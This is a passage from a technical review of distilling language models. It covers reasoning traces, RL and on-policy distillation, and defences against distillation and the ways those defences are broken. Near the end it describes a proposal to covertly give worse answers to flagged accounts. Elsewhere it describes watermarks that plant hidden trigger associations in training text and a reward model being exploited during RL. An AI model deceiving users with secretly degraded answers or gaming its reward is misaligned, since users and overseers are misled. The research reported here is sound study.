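The small number of examples favours the second explanation, because a thousand solutions cannot cover much of competition mathematics. The solutions do not all need to be right, either. Muennighoff and colleagues graded their 1,000 solutions and found that only 53.6% were correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers and found none clearly better than training on everything. The company in the hypothetical run above might therefore have gained little by discarding every wrong answer.

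Changes in the students' wording are consistent with this. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that after fine-tuning on long traces or a large teacher's solutions, the tokens whose rank among the student's predictions changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Hu and colleagues found that their distilled model used more logical connectors and more human-sounding phrases, and that it more often tried several approaches to a problem and commented on its own progress. Unlike the students that copied ChatGPT's lists, these students also solved more problems, so the changes in wording may be more than surface style.

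DeepSeek's 32B model, trained with RL alone, scored 47.0 on AIME, 91.6 on MATH-500 and 55.0 on GPQA. Muennighoff and colleagues' student, trained on 1,000 Gemini traces and tested without forced extra thinking, scored 50.0, 92.6 and 56.6. The scores are close, though the two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Since the RL model had no teacher's text to learn from, the student could apparently have made most of the same gains without the 1,000 traces.

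Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have contained text from reasoning models, so DeepSeek repeated its RL experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the Instruct version, so at least some of the reasoning ability does not depend on such text.

Drawing out existing skill does not explain everything, though. DeepSeek's distilled 32B student reached 72.6 on AIME, far above both of the models that scored around 50, and it took 800,000 examples to get there. If the traces only switched on a way of working, the extra examples should have added little. Muennighoff and colleagues also let the original Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, and this did not catch up with their fine-tuned student. (The test is imperfect, because a model can find the right answer sometimes without finding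 it most often.)

Each explanation probably accounts for a different part of the gain. A few hundred to a thousand traces are enough to get a well-pretrained 32B model to reason at length, and many teacher models could supply them. The improvement from about 50 to over 70 on AIME seems closer to ordinary learning, which needs a large collection of good traces. A small collection cannot make up for a weak pretrained model.

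### Answers, summaries and full traces

API customers mostly don't see full reasoning traces, so what they can learn from the remaining text matters more than what DeepSeek could learn from its own model. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three commercial teachers: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, and the problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

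| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini's outputs | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Claude's outputs | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT's outputs | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The paper describes the closed models' outputs as traces in an appendix but as summaries in the introduction. The second description fits what such providers usually return. Training on these outputs rather than on answers alone raised scores by about 50 points on GSM8K and by 1 to 5 points on MATH.

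Allouah and colleagues also trained the same student on full traces from an open-weight teacher, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B, and the student scored 58.0% on GSM8K. A small open model with visible reasoning was a slightly better teacher than three much stronger commercial models with shortened reasoning. When they compared output formats, full traces were again the most useful, followed by summaries, and bare answers generally came last. Hiding the full trace makes distillation less effective, but on easy problems the difference is only a few points.

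The gain on MATH may have been small because summaries of long competition solutions left out the steps the student needed most, while a summary of a grade-school solution may contain nearly every step. The small training set, about 5,000 problems, may also have limited the gain.

The student's size alone does not explain the result, because a 3B model can solve half of MATH. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Instruct version of the same model on short solutions from an open-weight teacher, and it scored 50.9% on MATH and 77.5% on GSM8K. Their student had the advantage of Meta's instruction training. Training the plain version on about 5,000 outputs from a frontier model did not bring it anywhere near that MATH score.

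A pretrained model that solves fewer than 1% of GSM8K's grade-school problems is probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. Some of the 50-point gain may therefore come from learning that form, and some from arithmetic the model could already do.

### Small students and unsuitable teachers

Li and colleagues studied how the best training text depends on the student. They had several teachers solve the 7,500 training problems of MATH, fine-tuned ten students on the solutions and averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher of the same family. The table shows the results for the Qwen students.

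| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of 3B and below learned more from short solutions, and the two smallest learned more from the small teacher. Students of 7B and above learned more from long traces and from the large teacher. This is the pattern mentioned above that Li and colleagues named the small model learnability gap. The gap was narrower for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics, which suggests that missing subject knowledge is part of the cause. It was wider for plain pretrained models than for Instruct versions.

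A student model with 3 billion parameters that trained on one part long reasoning traces to four parts short solutions scored 45.9, higher than when it trained on either alone.

The gap in these experiments is real but probably not a fixed limit. DeepSeek's 1.5B student trained largely on long traces and scored 83.9% on MATH-500. It started from a mathematics model and had about 100 times as many examples as the students in these experiments. Li and colleagues' test method may also have exaggerated the gap. They had each student always write its most likely next token, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more and gives unstable scores. Any small student that fell into a loop would have received no credit for the reasoning it had learned.

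A model's own test scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches, even for a 7B student. Guha and colleagues compared R1, QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus as teachers. R1 outscored QwQ by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam problems. Yet QwQ's students scored higher on average than R1's, by 1.9 points when trained on answers to programming questions and by 2.6 when trained on answers to mathematics questions. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was a much worse teacher than either. The student trained on its answers to programming questions averaged 0.5% in programming, compared with 29.5% for QwQ's student.

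A rival therefore gains less than one might expect from access to the best model, and may do better with a weaker one whose text suits its student model. It has to run experiments to find the best teacher, which adds to the cost of distillation.

### Knowledge and transfer between subjects

Factual knowledge seems to pass from teacher to student less easily than methods of reasoning. Training on general ChatGPT conversations lowered LLaMA's scores on factual questions. Trained on R1's traces, the 32B student recovered about 0.86 of the gap on AIME but about 0.58 on GPQA, which requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning. However, only about 1% of the training examples were in science, so the difference may partly reflect DeepSeek's choice of examples.

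OpenThinker3's results suggest something similar. The model beat DeepSeek's 7B student on 11 of 12 tests. The exception was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, where it scored 10.2% and DeepSeek's student scored 12.4%.

The gains extended beyond the tests that researchers trained for. Guha and colleagues set aside four tests until they had finished designing their training set, and OpenThinker3 did well on three of them: two newer mathematics competitions and a later set of programming problems. Some gains also carried over to other subjects. Students trained only on the best mathematics questions averaged 45.6% in science, compared with 43.2% for students trained on physics questions.

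On programming tests, by contrast, students trained on mathematics averaged 12.4%, while those trained on a good set of programming questions averaged 25.3%. A developer that wants a strong programming model therefore has to collect programming traces, even if it already has many mathematics traces.

All of these tests use short problems with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek reports its distilled models' scores only in mathematics, science questions and programming contests, and gives none for factual recall, writing or work on real software projects. R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults. This was slightly fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved, although R1 scored much higher in competition mathematics.

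## Experiments on skills learned by reinforcement learning

R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while its students were trained on reasoning traces it had already written. A developer that wants to match such a teacher, or to train a model for long tasks such as repairing software, needs to know how far training on the teacher's text can replace reinforcement learning.

### From a cold start to the model's own attempts

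A typical recipe begins with a "cold start", which is SFT on worked solutions. Afterwards the model writes its reasoning in a usable form and solves at least some hard problems. The developer then runs RL on tasks that a program can check, for example against a known answer or with software tests. Many developers then fine-tune on the best attempts and run more RL.

In *DeepSeek-R1* the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the score

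*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those of the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

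A cold start saves effort by making more questions useful for training. A model that solves a certain kind of question once in 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once in 16 attempts on only 1.6% of such questions. If a cold start raises its success rate to 10%, that figure rises to 81%, or about fifty times as many questions. Without a cold start, the developer has to run more attempts or begin with easier questions.

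The teacher's text can't replace the student's own attempts, because it contains none of the student's mistakes for RL to correct. In principle, a developer could treat the teacher's text as the student's attempt and weight it by the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. But if the student gives each token a probability 10% lower than the teacher does, the weight for a trace of 5,000 tokens is 0.9⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²²⁹. Training on the trace without the weight is SFT.

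Developers can therefore use outside outputs as starting examples, task prompts or grades for the student's work. Lambert expects starting examples to help most when a model moves into a new subject, such as the research problems in the physics test CritPt, where American companies are far ahead. Lambert says prompts are often the hardest part to get, especially when each needs an environment, the simulated workspace in which an agent acts.

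A language model can also help build checkers. For 7,655 programming problems that had no public tests, DeepSeek used its own V2.5 model to write programs that generated test cases. It used correct submissions to remove faulty tests, and kept tests that caught errors in incorrect submissions. A closed model could have written the tests, but DeepSeek would still have needed the submissions to check them.

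### R1-Zero

DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero without a cold start, by applying RL directly to its pretrained model V3-Base and rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 75.8% against 71.5%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning, so RL had produced the habits that other developers copy from traces.

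However, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with R1's 83.3%. DeepSeek therefore gave R1 a cold start, mainly to make it more pleasant to use. The training examples were R1-Zero's correct solutions, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a more natural style. The model trained on these scored only 59.0% on AIME, and the next stage of RL raised its score to 74.0%.

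DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours and cost $202,000, while training R1 took 41,000 hours and cost $82,000. The cold start may explain part of the saving, but the two runs also differed in other ways.

R1-Zero shows that a developer with a strong pretrained model can teach it to reason without a separate set of traces from another model. Text from other models may still have contributed to the skill, though. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not include these answers deliberately.

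For smaller models, distillation has often beaten RL alone, as in DeepSeek's 32B comparison. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar but much smaller difference in results from the French company Mistral, whose 24B model averaged 60.7 after distillation and 58.9 after RL alone. But the result depends on the quality of the RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics tests. The version distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%, compared with 93.6% for one trained with DAPO, a strong RL recipe, and 85.1% for one trained by RL on easier questions.

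### Reliability and new ability

On-policy distillation combines reinforcement learning (RL) with distillation. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher gives the probability that it would have written each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary RL gives one score for a whole attempt, and the feedback covers situations the student actually reaches. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. Most closed models' APIs do not provide these, so the teacher is usually the developer's own model or an open-weight one.

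*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested how much small students gain from this, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3 models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion weights as the students. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on three mathematics tests, in a single attempt and in at least one of 32 to 48 attempts. In one setting the models answered directly, and in the other they reasoned at length first.

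| Student | One attempt, before | Many attempts, before | One attempt, after | Many attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 79.1 |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 72.5 |
| 0.6B, direct | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.3 |
| 4B, long reasoning | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.5 |
| 1.7B, long reasoning | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 62.8 |
| 0.6B, long reasoning | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 52.1 |

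In every row, the student's single-attempt score after distillation is below what it could reach in many attempts before distillation. The same was true in all 27 combinations of student size, test and training method. The paper calls this a ceiling, but it is partly a result of comparing one attempt with many. When answering directly, the teacher solved only 59.5% in one attempt, less than the two larger students had reached in many, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have scored below their ceilings. With long reasoning, the teacher solved 85.7%, so a student that matched it would have exceeded its ceiling, but none did.

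Distillation mostly made the students more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. Problems they had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of the gain. The clearest exception was the 4B student with long reasoning on AIME 2026, where the number of problems it solved at least once rose from 12 to 21 out of 30.

The two smaller students also had trouble ending their reasoning. The teacher gave almost no signal to stop except where the student already stopped, so a student that kept going never learned where to finish. Among the distilled students' unfinished attempts, 21% to 30% contained the correct value, four to seven times the rate expected by chance. Part of the students' apparent inability to solve problems is therefore a failure to stop and give an answer.

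Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, found that the effect depends on the subject. They trained students of 1.5 to 1.7 billion weights on eight student–teacher pairs, most with a teacher trained by RL, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Single-attempt scores rose for all eight pairs. The share of problems solved at least once rose by 7 and 18 points in programming and by about 9 points on factual questions, but fell by 2.5 to 7.9 points for three of the four pairs in mathematics.

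A student can become more reliable and still lose the ability to solve some problems. Suppose it solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 70% and 0%. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 35%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts falls from 82% to 50%.

So on-policy distillation can extend a student's abilities, at least in programming. The gain on factual questions is weaker evidence, because a student given 1,024 attempts may guess correctly by luck. In mathematics, distillation mainly improves reliability, which is still valuable for agents because even rare errors can ruin a long task.

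### Learning from a teacher that returns only text

Several groups have looked for ways to give student models feedback on their own attempts when the teacher returns only text. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lets the student query the teacher for advice during long tasks such as programming, online shopping and building web pages. The student chooses when to query and what to write, and the teacher never acts in the environment.

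The system saves runs in which the student asked for advice and succeeded. Later, the student attempts the same task without help, and a second copy of the student that can see the saved run computes a probability for each token of the attempt. Training moves the student towards tokens to which the copy assigns higher probability, while RL also trains it on the task's own reward. The copy's token probabilities take the place of the teacher's, which the API does not provide.

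The student was Qwen3.5-4B and the teacher was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Luo and colleagues used only the teacher's text output. The table shows the average score on 640 test tasks, which the student attempted without access to the teacher, and the gap recovered, *r*.

| Training | Score | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 0 |
| Advice and RL, no distillation update | 47.5 | 0.06 |
| ActionOPD, the best of five other text-only methods | 51.2 | 0.17 |
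| No communication: the student's own unaided successes as reference | 52.1 | 0.19 |
| CAMP-I, RL without a teacher | 54.2 | 0.25 |
| Advice and RL, with imitation of the successful runs | 55.4 | 0.29 |
| Full method | 59.8 | 0.41 |
| Teacher | 80.7 | 1 |

The student trained without the distillation update scored 62.4 when it could ask for advice but only 47.5 when it could not, so it had learned to use help but not to manage without it. Imitation brought the score to 55.4, which is 1.2 points above RL without a teacher, a difference that could easily be chance on 640 tasks. The full method gained 14.5 points and RL without a teacher gained 8.9, so the teacher perhaps contributed 5 or 6 points.

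The student closed 85% of its gap with the teacher in building web pages but only 19% in programming, where its score rose from 27.3 to 36.7 and the teacher scored 78.1.

A 9B student trained in the same way improved on two outside tests of coding agents, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro V2. Its average score rose from 23.1 to 30.3, close to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 30.6. That larger model is a modest comparison because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. Luo and colleagues report no result for RL alone on these tests, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the teacher.

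The method requires little help from the teacher. The student model sent queries for advice in at most about 55% of the runs where it could, so no more than about 3,500 of the 6,400 training runs involved the teacher. The queries were about particular tasks, much like an ordinary customer's.

Another line of work needs no live access to the teacher. In an adversarial method called GAD, a critic model learns to tell stored teacher answers from the student's, and the student's reward is higher when the critic scores its answer as more like the teacher's. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this method. The critic can succeed by giving all the student's answers equally low scores, but RL learns only from differences between those scores. In about one group in twelve, the student's eight answers got nearly the same score.

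Cui and colleagues changed the critic's training to spread these scores out and also enlarged the differences before each RL update. With GPT-5 as the teacher and a 3B student, a judge model's average rating of chat answers rose from 45.8 before training to 47.1 with imitation, 48.4 with GAD and 50.2 with the new method. GPT-5 got 51.2, so *r* was 0.23 for imitation, 0.49 for GAD and 0.81 for the new method. Higher ratings may not mean the student became more capable, since early imitations of ChatGPT also impressed raters without becoming more capable. On Luo and colleagues' long tasks, GAD alone lowered the student's score from 45.3 to 15.5, but a student that imitated the teacher's responses before GAD scored 48.9.

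The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, but the cost grows with the number of attempts. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million. If each attempt were 8,000 tokens long and a closed model's input price were $5 per million tokens, grading them all would cost about $213,000, roughly as much as the training itself. A large company could pay that, so cost alone does not rule out using a closed model as the grader.

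The quality of the grades is a harder problem. DeepSeek used V3's judgments to train a model that rewards helpful answers. With long training on this reward, the reward kept rising while programming results fell, so DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 steps. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, rewarding a model for meeting standards drawn from the teacher's answers gave a score of 49.6, and rewarding it for agreeing with the teacher's decisions gave 51.2, compared with 54.2 for the tasks' own rewards. Luo and colleagues ran these rival methods themselves and may have tuned them less carefully than their own.

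### Agent skills and specialist teachers

An agent that imitates a teacher learns a usable way of working and gains some of the teacher's success rate. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults. A fine-tuned 30B model solved 35.8% of the tasks, and a specialist copy trained further with RL solved 51.2%. A student that imitated the specialist's runs solved 45.8%, closing 65% of the gap (*r* = 0.65). But in following instructions, imitation closed the whole gap.

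A customer of a closed model would probably do worse than this in software work, because Ma and colleagues had their specialist's complete runs and the specialist had started as a copy of the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that imitation recovers most of the gain when specialist and student stay close.

To get the rest of the teacher's skill, a developer has to rebuild the training that produced it. Ma and colleagues trained their software specialist model on about 150,000 attempts, each with up to 50 rounds of interaction. Every attempt needs a working copy of a software project, tests that the agent can't cheat, and computing power to run both the model and the project. DeepSeek did little RL on software tasks for R1 because checking each attempt took too long.

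Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) makes better use of RL training. The developer trains one copy of its model per subject with RL, then has a fresh copy attempt tasks from all subjects. The specialist for each task scores the attempt token by token, and the fresh copy is trained on those scores. Ma and colleagues used this method to train a student model that reached 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified and closed between 91% and 95% of the gap to the specialist in each of three subjects. MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309B-parameter model trained with MOPD, beat its specialists on five of seven tests.

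An outside teacher works poorly in this step, even when its probabilities are available. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with the much stronger Qwen3-235B, *r* over all subjects fell from 0.94 to 0.60, and the student became slightly worse at mathematics than before. In a variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the student's mathematics scores fell below 1%. The larger model's probabilities were too different from the student's for stable training. This result comes from only one outside teacher, and the experiments above show that a larger teacher from the same family can work.

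Developers have adopted MOPD quickly. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes training specialists and merging them as the characteristic recipe of 2026, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that use MOPD. DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers, according to *UI-MOPD* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, including separate ones for coding, tool use and search. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 instead merges its specialists by fine-tuning on their traces, Interconnects reports.

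MOPD could reduce dependence on closed models, because its last step uses specialists that developers train themselves. Lambert argues that distillation from other companies' models already matters less than it did, since RL now provides more of the final performance. But MOPD could also increase the benefit of a small amount of outside text. If a closed model's traces give one specialist a better start, the merging step should transfer most of that benefit to the final model without harming its other skills. Ma and colleagues did not test this, but they did start from open models' outputs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote their first training examples for following instructions, and other open models wrote those for software.

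## Experiments on outputs designed to resist distillation

A provider can alter a model's outputs to make them worse training data, but paying customers need the same outputs to be useful. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, express this as two conditions on accuracy, *A*:

*A*(student trained on original outputs) − *A*(student trained on altered outputs) > δ

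*A*(original teacher) − *A*(altered teacher) ≤ ε

Here δ should be large and ε close to zero. Accuracy doesn't fully measure usefulness, because some customers also want reasoning they can check. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that unnatural traces are harder to imitate but less useful to legitimate users.

Most providers already withhold token probabilities and replace full reasoning traces with summaries. Researchers have also tried changing how the teacher samples its tokens, rewriting finished traces with another model, and giving replies an unusual style. The DOGe method instead retrains the teacher's last layer so that all its outputs are poor training data for a student model.

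### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed the probabilities from which the teacher draws each token. The provider doesn't know what student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy. It copies the proxy and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original proxy does, training on that token should make a student worse too. The score for each possible next token is

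Δ = (log *p*_worse − log *p*_proxy) / *s*,

where *s* is the size of the shift. The teacher then samples tokens in proportion to

exp(log *p*_T / τ + λΔ),

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, τ is 1, and λΔ is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second. The second token's weight rises from 0.4 to about 1.09, so the teacher now chooses it 64% of the time.

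The teacher was DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. At a setting where the teacher still got 70% of answers right, training on its traces made the student worse than it had been without distillation. Savani and colleagues could get the same effect by making the teacher's sampling more random, but only once its accuracy had fallen to 20%.

However, an undefended version of this teacher solves 87% of GSM8K's grade-school problems, so a drop to 70% is a large loss for customers. The text also gets worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In one published example, a problem about a painter's sales, the teacher's trace contained repetitions of the word "fiber" and a refusal to help with sales calculations before it reached the correct answer. A customer who only wanted the number would lose little, but one who wanted to check the reasoning would have to search for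 it.

### Students that adapt

Savani and colleagues trained their student on all the traces equally. Allouah and colleagues tested a student that estimates how useful each trace is and gives more weight to the more useful ones. This student sends no extra queries, so its score is a lower bound on what a determined rival could recover.

They also proposed Product-of-Experts (PoE), a defence that needs less compute. It samples in proportion to *p*_T^(1−γ) × *p*_proxy^γ, a blend of the teacher's probabilities and the proxy's, which steers the teacher away from text to which the small proxy model assigns low probability. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. ADS stands for antidistillation sampling.

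| Test and defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| MATH, ADS | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH, PoE | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, ADS lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5. Across both tests and both defences, between 23% and 40% of the apparent protection remained against the adaptive student. ADS also lowered the teacher's GSM8K score by 5 points, so it hurt honest customers about as much as it hurt the adaptive rival. It nearly tripled the time needed to generate an answer there, too. The trade-off was better on MATH, where the teacher lost less than the student, but the student's scores on that test were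 low even without a defence.

A judge model rated PoE's traces easier to check than those from ADS. ADS was also sensitive to the choice of proxy. When Allouah and colleagues used a smaller proxy without changing the defence's strength, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%, and they had to retune it.

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little without a description of the attacker. They specify the query budget, the data budget and the interface, meaning everything a customer can send and everything the API returns. The original test of ADS assumed an attacker who sent each of 5,231 prompts once and used the replies without processing them.

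Small changes to these assumptions removed most of the protection. Libon and colleagues tested five strengths of ADS, all of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate. A simple clean-up of the collected text brought students back above their undistilled level at all five strengths. With twice as many queries as prompts, students recovered almost fully at the three weakest. Some APIs also let customers write the opening of the model's reply. With that option and enough queries, students recovered almost fully at all five strengths. Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

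A provider can't easily solve this with a strict limit on queries, because honest customers who get a bad answer will ask again, and they have to do so more often when the defence is stronger. Libon and colleagues estimated how many queries an honest customer would need to get correct answers and allowed the student the same number. At the stronger settings, that was enough for nearly complete recovery.

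A rival would probably also train its student with RL after distillation, which none of these tests included. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tried this with a student of 0.5 billion weights and three strengths of ADS, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. Traces from the two weaker versions still worked as a cold start. After RL, students trained on them did almost as well as a student trained on unaltered traces, and better than one trained by RL alone. The strongest version did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the teacher nearly useless.

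Summaries had the same weakness. The researchers trained a 3B student on text reconstructed from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After RL, it did about as well as a student trained on the models' full hidden traces, which the researchers had obtained through a flaw they reported to the providers. These RL experiments used only small students and mathematics tests, so summaries may offer more protection in long agent tasks or against larger students. Even so, the advantage that full traces seem to give right after fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a provider gains by hiding them.

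### Rewriting the trace

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had a second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, rewrite each of the teacher's finished traces, without changing how the teacher sampled them. To find instructions for the rewriter, they had a language model propose candidates, trained proxy students on the rewritten traces and kept the instructions that lowered the students' accuracy most.

Allouah and colleagues report the best results of any defence here. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a Llama-3.2-3B student fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. A company protecting its strongest model may not see that improvement, because it may not have a rewriter that can correct the model.

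Allouah and colleagues examined the published training data and found that rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to 2. About 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer, so in most cases the defence had deleted the reasoning and left little more than an answer. The student's low score is therefore unsurprising, since their own student had improved very little on the same test when trained on bare answers.

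This also changes how to interpret the tests against adaptive students. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues report that paraphrasing the traces, or giving more weight to their key steps, made students worse instead of helping them recover. But a two-word trace has almost nothing to paraphrase and no steps to emphasise. The experiment shows that withholding reasoning is effective against a student that only does supervised fine-tuning, but customers lose access to the reasoning too.

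The same rewriting method can mark text so that a provider can later recognise a student trained on it. The rewriter inserts a secret association between a trigger and a target into 10% of the traces, and the provider asks the suspected model about the trigger. With 20 questions, the test detected 99% to 100% of the distilled students across three model families or sizes, with false alarms in at most 2% of trials. Three attempts to remove the mark failed and made the students less accurate.

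A watermark like this doesn't prevent distillation, but it could provide evidence that is often missing from accusations about commercial models. In the tests, however, the student learned from a single teacher and had no later RL training. A developer that mixes text from many sources might dilute the watermark.

### Changing the style

Earlier experiments found that distilled students pick up much of their teacher's wording. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) therefore tried to make replies harder to learn from by giving them an erratic style. Their teacher, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 200 questions normally and again in each of four styles: terse notes, an unrelated digression, a wrong start followed by a correction, and dense jargon.

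For each style, they averaged the difference between the two sets of answers in the model's activations, the internal numbers that its layers compute for each token. During later replies they replaced an activation *x* with

*x* + α‖*x*‖*v*,

where *v* is the average difference scaled to length 1, ‖*x*‖ is the size of the activation and α is the strength. The system picks one of the styles for each request, so that a rival can't learn to recognise a single pattern.

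Across four students and two mathematics tests, accuracy fell by about 6% to 12%. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. The method needs no proxy and made generation 18% slower, mostly because the replies were longer. With the same teacher, generation took 3.6 times as long as normal with ADS and 5.5 times as long with DOGe, whose replies often repeated themselves endlessly. About 19% of the ADS replies had no final answer, compared with 1% of the replies with altered style.

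A customer would still notice the difference between the altered replies and normal ones. A judge model gave the altered replies 3.7 out of 5 for coherence and 4.1 for helpfulness, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay don't report scores for normal replies, so the size of the drop in quality is unknown. At one stronger setting, the teacher rounded too early and calculated a babysitter's pay as $9.96 instead of $10.

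Ngo and Chattopadhyay also found that a capable language model could remove the protection by rewriting the replies into plain text that student models learned from easily. They acknowledge that a rival willing to pay for this can substantially undermine the defence.

### Earlier defences that failed

Libon and colleagues see a pattern familiar from adversarial machine learning, the study of how models behave under deliberate attack. Researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a classifier err, and tested them against fixed attacks. Others then broke these defences with attacks designed for each one. The same happened to defences against jailbreaking and to tools that alter artists' pictures to stop image generators from learning their style.

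The artists' tools are the closest comparison because they also put the defence into material that the other side keeps. A provider can't strengthen the protection in a reply after sending it, but a rival can store the text and try new methods on it indefinitely.

One adversarial example may be enough to fool a classifier, but a distiller needs many useful replies, so a defence can have some value just by making them more expensive. The evidence so far suggests that the added expense is small. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, processing the text costs little compared with the RL that follows, and any output that keeps the useful content of a trace probably keeps most of its training value too. For example, removing steps from a proof would hinder a mathematician who asked for the proof as much as it would hinder a rival.

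According to the paper, defences that examine many related queries together are more promising, but existing ones detect distillation campaigns only after they have happened. The paper also describes refusals as reasonable in narrow, dangerous subjects. Claude Fable 5's safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped one rival from using Claude to improve the hacking skills of its own model.

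Libon and colleagues warn that overstated results could do harm if companies or lawmakers rely on them. A provider that believes altered outputs protect its model may put less effort into other measures.

### Secretly worse answers for suspect accounts

Altering every reply makes the product worse for everyone, so Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose altering only the replies to accounts that a detector has flagged, without telling those customers. A ban alerts a distiller, who can then open new accounts, but one who receives subtly bad text may spend a lot of money before discovering the problem.

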